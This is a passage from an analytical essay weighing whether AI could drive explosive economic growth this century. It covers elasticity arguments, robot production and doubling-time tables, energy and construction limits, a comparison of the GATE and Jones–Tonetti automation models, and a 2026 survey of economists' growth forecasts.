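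The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between remote and physical work. Barnett's most cautious value is 0.5, a common estimate of the elasticity between food and other goods. Even unlimited remote work would then multiply output only by 1/0.66, or about 1.5, because physical work would limit output. Displaced workers would enlarge the physical workforce by about a quarter, raising the multiple to about 1.9. Barnett thinks an elasticity of 10 is more likely, in which case output would grow more than tenfold.

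If the change took ten years, growth would average about 7% a year in the cautious case and 26% with a tenfold gain. Even the higher rate is a little below the 30% a year for ten years in Davidson's tree, although a faster change could push growth above 30% for a few years.

Barnett's main evidence for a high elasticity is the pandemic. In early 2020 roughly a third of American workers switched to working from home, yet GDP fell by only about 9%. But this mostly suggests that many office workers don't need an office, and is little evidence that extra remote work could replace a builder or a nurse. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* adds that if firms use different mixes of remote and physical work, the elasticity can start high and fall below 1 as remote work becomes abundant, which would end the fast growth. In a model by Konrad Kording and a co-author, discussed on the podcast Justified Posteriors,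 output similarly levels off however much AI there is, because the physical sector does not grow with it.

### Erdil's later date

Ege Erdil, whose growth model with Besiroglu priced a machine worker at $15,000, has long expected AI to take decades to automate remote work. Understanding AI interviewed him for *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, which reports that his estimate at the time was about 40 years. The article adds that automating every remote job would raise output a great deal but probably not cause explosive growth on its own, because most jobs require physical work.

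By April 2025, Erdil's median AI timeline had fallen to about 20 years, with a 30% chance within ten. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he estimated that remote work earns about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If the chip maker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its long-run pace, it would reach that level in seven or eight years, but he expected growth to slow well before then, as it did for internet companies after 2000. He also thought that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced, and that the world could afford this in about 20 years.

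Erdil does not expect faster economic growth until AI has automated much of the economy. In his view, growth accelerates when people reinvest output in machines, chips and better technology all at once, which a data centre full of AI researchers cannot do alone. But he expects only a short gap between capable AI and faster growth. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a 2025 conversation that included Barnett, he estimated that AI able to do any remote job was about 30 years away and growth above 5% a year about 35 years away.

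He also said there that revenue had changed his mind more than any test score. In 2023 he had guessed that the leading AI companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined $100 billion in less than three. That is a reason to expect remote work to be automated sooner than Erdil predicted, but even his date of 2045 is 35 years before Davidson's deadline. Whether explosive growth happens this century therefore depends more on how much longer it takes to automate physical work.

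### Why robots might follow quickly

Davidson believed that virtual workers would soon produce good enough robots. According to Understanding AI, the usual argument is that AI would put far more brainpower into robotics research. This assumes that a shortage of ideas holds robotics back more than a shortage of practical trials, which nobody has established. Benjamin Jones, the economist who thought 30% growth very unlikely, told the same publication that robots that match people physically and mentally could bring "really rapid growth". So his doubts are partly about whether anyone will build such robots.

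Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that AI able to do all remote work could operate machines too, because it would have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and learning on the job. His argument does not depend on a burst of research, since people already fly drones, perform surgery and handle radioactive material by remote control. On a literal reading of Davidson's definition, his conclusion follows almost automatically, because operating a robot from a distance is a remote task. But AI that did only programming and paperwork would then not yet be a virtual worker. METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, so they are weak evidence about when AI will be able to control a robot.

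Erdil gives Moravec's paradox as a reason to expect a gap: the tasks that nearly everyone does easily tend to be the hardest for computers. Evolution has had a very long time to improve how people move and handle objects, but not how they play chess. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times as much computation to go from club player to world champion. People differ far less at assembling furniture than at chess, which suggests that even the clumsiest people use abilities that are hard to copy.

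Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, estimates how much dexterity an automated economy would need by working out which jobs would remain if the economy's only purpose were to build more machines. There would be no waiters, teachers or babysitters, and heavy industry would dominate. More than half of the remaining tasks are either unnecessary without human staff or possible to do remotely. Another 6% involve operating vehicles and machines, and 8% involve inspecting things or reading instruments. The last 33% require movement and skilled hands.

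About half of that manual work is in factories, where engineers can redesign the process to suit a robot. About a third is outdoors. The remaining 18% is mostly maintenance and repair, which Binder considers particularly difficult to automate because every breakdown is different and the faulty part is often hard to reach. He thinks machines could do most construction work, but this is more of an impression, because he did not go through it task by task.

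The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that no robot hand has shown much general dexterity, and that current methods will not produce it because they ignore touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Binder replies that people with two-fingered hooks for hands farm, weld and work on building sites, and that people with numbed fingertips can still lift a full glass without spilling it. These examples show that a clever operator can do a lot with crude hands, though often slowly. Slowness might not matter much if robots are cheap. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. At a third of the speed, it would take 18 weeks. These figures exclude electricity, repairs and computing.

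### Robots in 2026

Robots that cheap are already on sale but cannot yet do the work. The Chinese company Unitree charges about $13,500 for a child-sized humanoid, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of each kind manufacturers made in 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
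|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The fast growth in humanoid robots can mislead, because output started from almost nothing and most buyers want the machines for research or publicity. Output of robotic arms, which do real work in factories, has taken eight years to double. The arms are strong and precise, but engineers have had to plan almost every movement in advance, which often costs several times as much as the arm itself. Binder expects capable AI to remove most of that cost.

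Robots have recently improved quickly at tasks that need judgement. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household tasks that he thought were beyond existing robots. Within a few months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them, using simple grippers. Holson then set harder tasks. When Binder wrote, no robot had done these, and no machine could lay out a whole bundle of electrical wiring, because loose cables move unpredictably. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave 2030 as his median date for robots that can run a household without help. He has a commercial interest in the answer, but even if such robots came 20 years later than that, they would arrive long before 2080.

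### How fast machines could multiply

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes what might happen next. Davidson and MacAskill set out the sequence in *When will AI transform the physical world?*: AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories build more of themselves without people, and eventually machines assemble products atom by atom.

The evidence gets weaker at each stage. Estimates of the gain from having AI direct human workers depend on how much better the best workers are than average ones. One critic objected that Davidson and Hadshar assumed too small a gap and so underestimated the gain. To estimate the fastest possible growth, Davidson and Hadshar looked at how quickly living things reproduce. A reader replied that evolution need not have produced the fastest possible rate, so machines might beat it. That is possible, but organisms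 are the only complete self-copying systems anyone has seen. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for output that doubles every week, which would require technology that does not exist.

Binder estimates how fast robots and factories could copy themselves with no new production technology beyond the AI and robots. He starts from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He adds the equipment and buildings each industry uses, and replaces the workers with robots and computer chips. He then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate how fast this economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

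Output doubles about once a year, because a dollar's worth of factories, power stations and robots produces about 70 cents' worth of new ones each year, and these start producing in turn. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of output and extra factories would have nobody to staff them. If robots and chips cost ten times as much, the doubling time would hardly change, since they make up a small part of what the economy builds. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

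Growth would start more slowly because the factories that make robots would have to be built first. Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Denain and Rivière estimated how fast manufacturers could expand during this period if demand for capable robots took off at the end of 2027 and people still ran the factories. They think manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 million to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision gears for the joints, which now limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Industry has grown about this fast before in an emergency. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it.

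Physical output could double every year while GWP grew by much less than 100%. GWP counts goods at their prices, and Binder declines to convert his figures to GWP because machine-made goods would become extremely cheap. If people spent most of their money on things that robots did not make, GWP would grow far more slowly than the number of factories. The gap would be smaller while most output went into building more machines. A forum user who shared a Forethought podcast interview with Binder thinks he has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said little about how likely it is. This is a fair criticism, because how much people would choose to reinvest cannot be inferred from a calculation of the fastest possible growth.

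### From 10 million robots to 3.5 billion

On Denain and Rivière's figures, manufacturers could build about 10 million capable robots within four years of demand taking off. Going from there to one robot for each of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would require a 350-fold increase, or about 8.5 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take about eight and a half years.

Growth could pass 30% earlier or later than that. Suppose output rises in proportion to the total number of workers, human and robot, and the number of human workers stays the same. If robots double every year, the total workforce grows by 30% a year once robots make up 30% of it. That takes 1.5 billion robots, about seven years after the first 10 million. If robots double only every two years, their number grows by 41% a year, so they have to make up 72% of the workforce before the total grows by 30% a year.

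The last column of the table shows the latest year in which a virtual worker could arrive and still bring 30% growth by 2100. It allows five years to develop the robots, which is a guess, and four to build the first 10 million.

| Time for robots to double | From 10 million to 3.5 billion | Share of workforce needed for 30% growth | Latest arrival of a virtual worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.5 years | 30% | 2084 |
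| 20 months | 14 years | 58% | 2076 |
| 2 years | 17 years | 72% | 2071 |
| 3 years | 25 years | Growth stays below 30% | None |

Davidson's deadline of 2080 is therefore reasonable if the number of robots doubles every 12 to 20 months. Each extra year of robot development makes the deadline a year earlier. A robot that worked day and night might replace four people, so two fewer doublings would be needed and the deadline would be two to four years later.

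The last row matters most because if robots took longer than about 2.6 years to double, building more of them would never bring growth to 30% without better technology, however early the virtual worker arrived. The doubling time therefore affects the conditional probability of explosive growth more than the deadline. Even if AI matched people at everything and was cheap to run, Barnett was only 70% to 80% sure that growth would exceed 30%.

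### Energy and materials

Physical resources could support a much larger economy. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's work, estimates that the world could use 1,000 times as much energy as it does now and build on about 100 times as much land as cities cover. By comparison, ten years of 30% annual growth would multiply output by only 14.

How fast people can expand the energy supply is a harder problem. A reader of *AI Timelines*, a debate between Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo, pointed out that world energy use has never doubled in less than about 18 years, and that a power station takes five to ten years to build. Binder expects electricity to be one of the slower parts of the build-out, with the first doubling taking four years and the second taking two. His schedule has no precedent, though the historical record isn't decisive, since nobody in the 1960s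 was trying to double the world's energy supply in four years.

Metals are less of a worry. Mining accounts for about 1% of output, so growth would slow only a little even if metals became several times more expensive. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. One reader replied to *The AI Industrial Explosion* that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, but objected that four hours of battery storage would be far too little to make solar power reliable.

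Binder calculates that an economy that avoided fossil fuels and reinvested everything it made would double in closer to two years than one. If people instead consumed half of what it made, doubling would take three or four years, and growth would be only 19% to 26% a year. Avoiding fossil fuels and consuming that much are both quite likely choices, and with today's technology the two together would prevent explosive growth.

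### Building time and permits

Slow construction has a similar effect. A factory that opens today was paid for out of output some years ago, when the economy was smaller. If everything takes L years to build, then, ignoring wear and tear,

growth rate = g × e^(−growth rate × L)

where g is the growth rate if building took no time, about 0.69 a year for an economy that doubles annually. With a delay of two years, the economy doubles every two years and grows by 41% a year. With a delay of five years, it takes about three years to double and grows by only 25%.

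In one calculation, Binder assumes six months for buildings and just over a month for equipment, and gets a doubling time of about 13 months with factories running at full capacity. Six months is fast by current standards. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after work began. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese factories usually take 10 to 12 months and Western ones two years or more, although manufacturers can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Construction alone would not easily explain a five-year delay for everything. Such a delay would probably also involve planning disputes and slow permits, which governments could shorten if they wanted to.

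Binder, like Davidson, doubts that regulation could stop the build-out for long, because one willing country would be enough to start it. But that country would also need a supply chain. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil discussed building a robot version of Shenzhen, the Chinese manufacturing centre, in a desert. He objected that chip production depends on materials and suppliers from all over the world, and that copying the whole supply chain would be very hard. He thought the growth could start in an area much smaller than the world, but probably not in a single city.

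A large industrial country could come much closer to supplying itself. China already builds factories faster than Western countries do, and its robot makers work close to their suppliers. If an economy with a fifth of world output doubled every two years while the rest of the world did not grow, annual world growth would pass 30% after about seven years.

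## Two models of a partly automated economy

Machines will probably take over some kinds of work years before others. In the meantime, growth depends on how much the work that people still do holds back everything else. Two recent models of this use nearly the same mathematics but reach very different results. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduces the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in which heavy investment in AI soon makes growth accelerate. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford economists Charles Jones, who makes the argument about weak links, and Christopher Tonetti calculate that if automation continues as it has since 1950, income per person in 2060 will be only 13% above its old trend.

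### When some tasks become free

Both models treat production as a long list of tasks, all of them essential. If the tasks matter equally, the formula is

output = (average of q^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where q is the amount of each task that people or machines do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Both models keep σ below 1. When σ is 0.5, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes

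output = 1 / (average of 1/q)

Suppose people do every task and q is always 1, so output is 1. AI then makes a share s of the tasks free, and firms use as much of them as they like. 1/q falls to zero for those tasks and stays at 1 for the rest. The average of 1/q is therefore 1 − s, and output rises to 1/(1 − s). Output doubles if half the tasks become free and rises tenfold if 90% do. Better AI cannot raise output any further while the other tasks stay as they are.

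This assumes that the people whose tasks AI took over do nothing else. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers, and the limit becomes 1/(1 − s)². Output can rise at most fourfold if half the tasks become free and at most a hundredfold if 90% do. For other elasticities, the limit is 1/(1 − s) raised to a power, which is σ/(1 − σ) if the displaced workers do nothing else and 1/(1 − σ) if they move. The table compares an elasticity of 0.5 with the values in the two models.

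| Elasticity between tasks | Half free, workers stay | Half free, workers move | 90% free, workers stay | 90% free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.61 (GATE) | 2.9 times | 5.8 times | 35 times | 345 times |

With these elasticities, the gain from making 90% of tasks free is about 13 times as large in GATE as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

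The growth rate also depends on how long the increase takes. A tenfold rise over 20 years means growth of 12% a year, but over nine years it means 29% a year, just short of explosive.

### How GATE works

In GATE, a single planner runs the world economy and tries to maximize people's consumption over time, giving somewhat less weight to the distant future. Each year, the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary machines and buildings, computer chips, research on better chips, and research on better software. The last three add to the world's stock of effective compute, which the planner splits between training AI and running it.

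The effective compute used in training determines which tasks AI can do. Up to a certain threshold, a bigger training run automates nothing new. Beyond it, every tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks until none are left. For example, if the threshold is six orders of magnitude below the requirement for full automation, each tenfold increase automates another sixth of tasks. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that rate AI would go from the threshold to full automation in six years.

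The computing power used to run the AI determines how much of each task it does. The model counts "digital workers" by dividing the computing power devoted to a task by the amount needed to match one person, which is higher for harder tasks. A system can also do some tasks slightly beyond its training by working on them for longer, but each digital worker then needs more computing power.

The task formula combines digital and human workers into a total amount of labour, which produces output together with machines and buildings. Users of the model can also add a fixed supply of land or natural resources. Higher output lets the planner invest more in AI, which adds to the total amount of labour, so growth can speed up. Expanding the stock of chips or machines very quickly costs extra, which limits this acceleration somewhat.

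### Explosive growth before full automation

Potlogea and Ho, economic researchers who worked on the model, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that with the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70%.

They then added three frictions. In the first, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they do less of it. In the second, investors think there is an even chance that AI will never get beyond 30% of tasks, which makes them more cautious. In the third, displaced workers can never move to another task. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive at about the point of full automation.

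Growth becomes explosive near full automation because no human task is left to hold back the rest. At GATE's elasticity, having AI do 40% of tasks at no cost while workers stay in their current tasks raises labour's contribution at most 2.2-fold. Growth of 12% a year would use up that gain in seven years, so the economy can sustain that rate only if AI soon automates 50% and then 60% of tasks. The simulated planner invests enough to make that happen.

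Real investors have spent far less on AI than this planner would. With its default settings, the model calls for investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of GWP, and predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Adding cautious investors and the shortfall in research only reduces the initial investment to about 15% of GWP. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project, among the largest announced, was to cost $500 billion.

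Potlogea and Ho argue that such huge investment could make economic sense, because the world pays about $50 trillion a year for labour and AI could eventually earn much of that. They take the gap between this investment and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little, but acknowledge that investors may see problems that the model leaves out. Either way, the model's dates are of little use, because they depend on that investment. The model's link between automation and growth is also less reliable than it looks, because with realistic investment AI would take longer to go from automating 40% of tasks to 60%, and growth along the way would be slower.

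Some of GATE's other omissions make growth faster in the model, and others make it slower. GATE does not treat physical tasks separately, so it includes no delay for building robots, and it ignores the time firms need to adopt AI. Both omissions speed up growth. But GATE also holds all technology outside AI constant, which slows growth because digital workers never invent better materials or new drugs.

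### Measuring 70 years of automation

Jones and Tonetti start from the historical record instead. No official statistics show what share of tasks machines had taken over in each decade, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. For American private business, the estimates rise from 33% of tasks in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people were still doing, compared with 4.2% in computer manufacturing.

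They then used the task formula to find the sources of growth. Labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, rose by 2.3% a year. When machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, workers can concentrate on the others. At an elasticity of 0.3, this alone raises labour productivity by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4%, which is enough to account for all the growth without people getting better at individual tasks. Jones and Tonetti doubt, for example, that a graduate today, without a computer, could write essays or invert matrices much better than a graduate in 1950.

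Machines, by contrast, improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. But this would have added little to growth if machines had not also taken on new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that without further automation after 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and machines do not explain, would not have happened. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become extremely cheap, but the remaining tasks would have limited growth.

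These figures depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines took over tasks at half the rate it estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results.

The evidence for a low elasticity is better. Published estimates of how easily machines replace labour in the economy as a whole mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because the estimates include the effect of firms automating more when wages rise. They also note that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though chips improved enormously. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheaper. This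 is good evidence that the elasticity is below 1, but it does not show whether it is 0.3 or 0.6, and the table shows how much that difference matters.

### Why the gains are small

The simplest calculation assumes that software, which accounts for 2% of GDP, becomes free. This raises GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than 1% at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by only 18%. According to Conversable Economist, Jones assumes in an article published in the summer of 2026 that cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs, and still finds a gain of only 19%. That result implies an elasticity of 0.2.

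These calculations assume that displaced workers stay idle. Suppose instead that they all move into physical jobs, doubling the workforce there. With the same elasticity of 0.3 and no extra machines, GDP rises by almost 50%. If firms also double the number of machines, GDP rises about 2.4-fold. That would be a huge change, but ten years of explosive growth would require a fourteenfold increase. In this model too, virtual workers would not be enough for explosive growth without capable robots.

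For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add a stock of ideas that makes machines and people more productive. When a machine becomes cheaper than a person at some task, firms automate it. The same happens in research, so automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. People in this economy always put 20% of output into machines and buildings and a fixed share into research, whereas the planner in GATE invests more when AI becomes more valuable.

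The projected gains have changed between versions. In the January draft by Jones and Tonetti, which used an elasticity of 0.5, output per person was 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above by 2060. Many discussions still quote those figures. The March version lowered the elasticity to 0.3, and the gains fell to 3% and 13%. Slides that Jones presented in May show 4% and 15%. The differences are small, and in every version growth barely speeds up before the middle of the century.

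The gains are more sensitive to the assumptions about AI. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti also added a one-off 25% increase in research productivity to the automation already in the model, which raised output in 2040 from 4% to 22% above trend. They call the 25% somewhat arbitrary, but the small gains clearly depend on the assumption that AI helps research about as much as earlier machines did.

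### The model's distant future

The outcome after 2100 depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti compare three possibilities, which all look the same for the first 75 years.

If machines can eventually do everything, growth becomes explosive. In a summary of a seminar on the model, Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, puts infinite income about two centuries away. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth speeds up for a while and then falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work. In the third case, the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never gets there. Growth then approaches

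long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

where Φ measures how strongly automation and new ideas reinforce each other. Jones and Tonetti put Φ at 0.95 and population growth at 1% a year, which gives long-run growth of 19% a year, although the economy takes a very long time to get close to it.

Small changes to Φ or population growth give very different results. If Φ were 0.9, long-run growth would be 9%, and if it were above 1, growth would become explosive. In the January draft, with the higher elasticity, Φ was 1.4. If population grew by only 0.1% a year, long-run growth would be about 2% even with a Φ of 0.95. Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to predict which of these outcomes will occur, least of all from ChatGPT's estimates of past automation.

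Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. The equivalent scenario in Jones's slides from May reaches 13% growth by 2040.

The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, so the actual economy is already behind it. But the explosion takes less than 40 years, so even if the faster improvement began in 2050, growth would pass 30% a year before 2100. The model therefore produces explosive growth this century if machines improve fast enough and can eventually do everything, even though economists cite it as a reason to expect little from AI. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between.

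### Where the disagreement comes from

Both models have weak links, and the bigger difference between them is how fast machines take over human tasks. Weak links still clearly matter, and *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to them.

The task formula makes it possible to compare the effects. If workers move to the remaining tasks and machines are plentiful, then approximately

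growth = share of remaining human tasks automated each year / (1 − σ)

For the economy to grow 30% a year, machines must take over about a sixth of the remaining tasks every year if the elasticity is 0.3, or about a tenth if it is 0.61, as in GATE. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have historically taken over 1.7% a year. Using GATE's elasticity cuts the required rate by less than half, which still leaves it about six times the historical rate.

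The models also differ in how long machines would take to do 40% of the work that people do now. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, this would take 30 years. In the earlier example of GATE's automation rule, where AI takes over a sixth of all tasks each year, it would take less than two and a half. Both models could therefore be right about the effect of automating 40% of today's human work and still give very different growth rates.

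The pace differs because Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from the history of all machines, while GATE ties automation to effective compute, which has grown far faster than the abilities of most machines ever did. GATE's planner also quickens the pace by investing an enormous share of output in AI. Neither way of projecting automation is obviously right. AI has improved much faster than ordinary machines, but skill at many computer tasks does not make it equally good at plumbing, and GATE cannot represent that difference.

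*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor, argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The argument about elasticity is correct, and it explains why Jones and Tonetti's own fast scenario produces explosive growth despite an elasticity of 0.3. The dates are much less secure, because they require capable robots to arrive very early. Bayesian Investor concedes that other limits, such as energy, would remain.

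Jones and Tonetti's gain of 13% by 2060 assumes that automation continues at roughly its historical pace. An economy like that does not have sufficiently advanced AI in Davidson's sense. The figure is a reasonable forecast if AI progress is disappointing, but it is little evidence about how likely explosive growth would be if sufficiently advanced AI did arrive. The simulation based on computer manufacturing is more relevant to that, as is whether a few tasks would still require humans.

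### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

The best-known low forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who, according to Potlogea and Ho, expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years. In a 2024 paper, he estimated that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points, or about 7% over a decade. Economists' estimates can therefore differ by a factor of seven or more even for the near future.

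AI could have an effect as small as Acemoglu estimates only if it changed a small part of the economy's work or saved little on each task, so his estimate leaves out AI that could do most jobs or greatly speed up research. Making software free would by itself add almost as much as he estimates. His estimate also stops in the mid-2030s, so someone could accept it completely and still expect explosive growth in the 2070s, after a virtual worker had arrived and factories had built enough robots.

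Acemoglu's forecast does conflict with GATE's default settings, which produce explosive growth within a few years. So far, the economy has behaved much more as he expected. That counts against GATE's assumptions about investment and the speed of automation, but not against its prediction for an economy in which AI can do everything.

### Work that people want people to do

Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people may still do for several decades, such as comforting a dementia patient, rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. A good enough robot could rewire the building, and few owners would mind. But people watch professional sport partly because the players are human, so better machines would not necessarily replace them. Many parents and patients might also prefer human teachers and nurses.

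Such preferences could limit growth permanently, since spending would shift towards the work still done by people as everything else became cheap. Economists call this the Baumol effect. But output could grow a lot before reaching that limit. On ChatGPT's estimates, people now do 19% of tasks. If they kept only 3% of all tasks, output would rise about fourteenfold, assuming an elasticity of 0.3, that displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs, and that machines kept pace. That is just enough for the ten years of 30% growth in Davidson's tree. If people kept 5%, output would rise less than sevenfold, enough for about seven years.

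Erdil and Besiroglu similarly accept in their 2023 review that regulation or a preference for human work could leave large parts of the economy unautomated. But they consider this a fairly weak argument against explosive growth, because output could still rise enormously before those parts held it back.

The argument requires displaced workers to be useful in the jobs that remain. If people kept 3% of tasks, each of those tasks would have more than six times as many workers as now. With six times as many teachers and carers, children could have much smaller classes and patients could get far more time with their carers. Six times as many professional footballers would add very little, since most people want to watch the best ones. If the extra workers added nothing, output would rise less than threefold, enough for only about four years of explosive growth. Much of the work that people prefer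 to get from other people is teaching and care, so many of the extra workers would probably be useful, but not all.

The automation also has to happen quickly. A fourteenfold increase spread over 50 years means growth of only 5.4% a year. Laws that protected human jobs for a few decades could therefore prevent explosive growth even if they eventually failed.

### About even odds, if the AI arrives

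After weighing these and other objections, Erdil and Besiroglu judged explosive growth by the end of the century to be about as likely as not. Their estimate assumes that AI has automated nearly all work or, in another version, that AGI has arrived this century. Multiplying it by Davidson's 45% chance that AI arrives in time gives an overall chance of about 23%. Davidson uses 60% instead of 50% and gets 27%.

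The two conditional figures are further apart than they look, because Erdil and Besiroglu's even chance assumes nearly complete automation. That includes physical work, so their figure applies to a world that already has capable robots. The chance should be lower after the arrival of a virtual worker alone. Erdil and Besiroglu were therefore more cautious than Davidson, even though they found that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all work.

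They were cautious partly because there were many plausible objections and partly, like Davidson, because the models had never been tested on such an economy. Potlogea and Ho reached a similar view two years later. GATE made them more confident that growth could accelerate sharply, but they still thought it a mistake to put the chance of explosive growth this century below 1% or above 99%. Almost everyone in the debate who isn't certain either way falls within that range.

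## What economists and bond markets expect

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth is about as likely as not once AI can do nearly all work, but most economists expect far slower growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists to suppose that AI will surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even under that assumption, the economists' median forecast for American growth in the late 2040s was 3.5% a year.

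### The 2026 survey

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They contacted 4,866 experts to recruit the 121 in the first three groups. Only two of the economists came from a list of famous economists that included Nobel laureates. Respondents took eight hours on average, so they probably thought harder about their answers than people do in most surveys.

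Respondents first judged how likely each of three scenarios was to best match AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid one, it outperforms people at most mental and physical work, runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

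The rapid scenario goes further than a virtual worker because it includes robots. These economists give it a 14% chance by 2030, so they take the possibility of such AI seriously. They mainly doubt that it would transform growth.

| Group | US growth 2045–2049, all things considered | US growth 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 10th to 90th percentile, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
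| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

For 2025 to 2029, the median was 2.5% in every group except the public, which gave 2.4%. Most official and private forecasts for those years are around 2%, so economists expect AI to help a little. Growth of 3.5% would be a large change by ordinary standards, making the American economy a quarter larger by 2050 than growth of 2.5% would. But it is close to the average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973, and far below 30%.

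The medians hide a lot of disagreement. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' individual forecasts for the rapid scenario and found a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% in the late 2040s. For the AI experts, the equivalent growth rate was 10%, which was also the cap placed on answers to stop a few extreme ones from dominating. Because of the cap, the pooled figures treat a forecast of 11% growth the same as one of 30%. The chance that the economists give to explosive growth by 2050, given the rapid scenario, must be below 10% and is probably far below it.

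Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to it, and much less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve. Experts who agreed on an arrival date could therefore still disagree widely about the probability of explosive growth given very capable AI.

### Slow diffusion

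The reason economists gave most often for their forecasts was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, falling immigration, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, adds that some economists doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. Some also thought that rapid progress in AI might lower GDP by causing unrest or leading many people to stop working.

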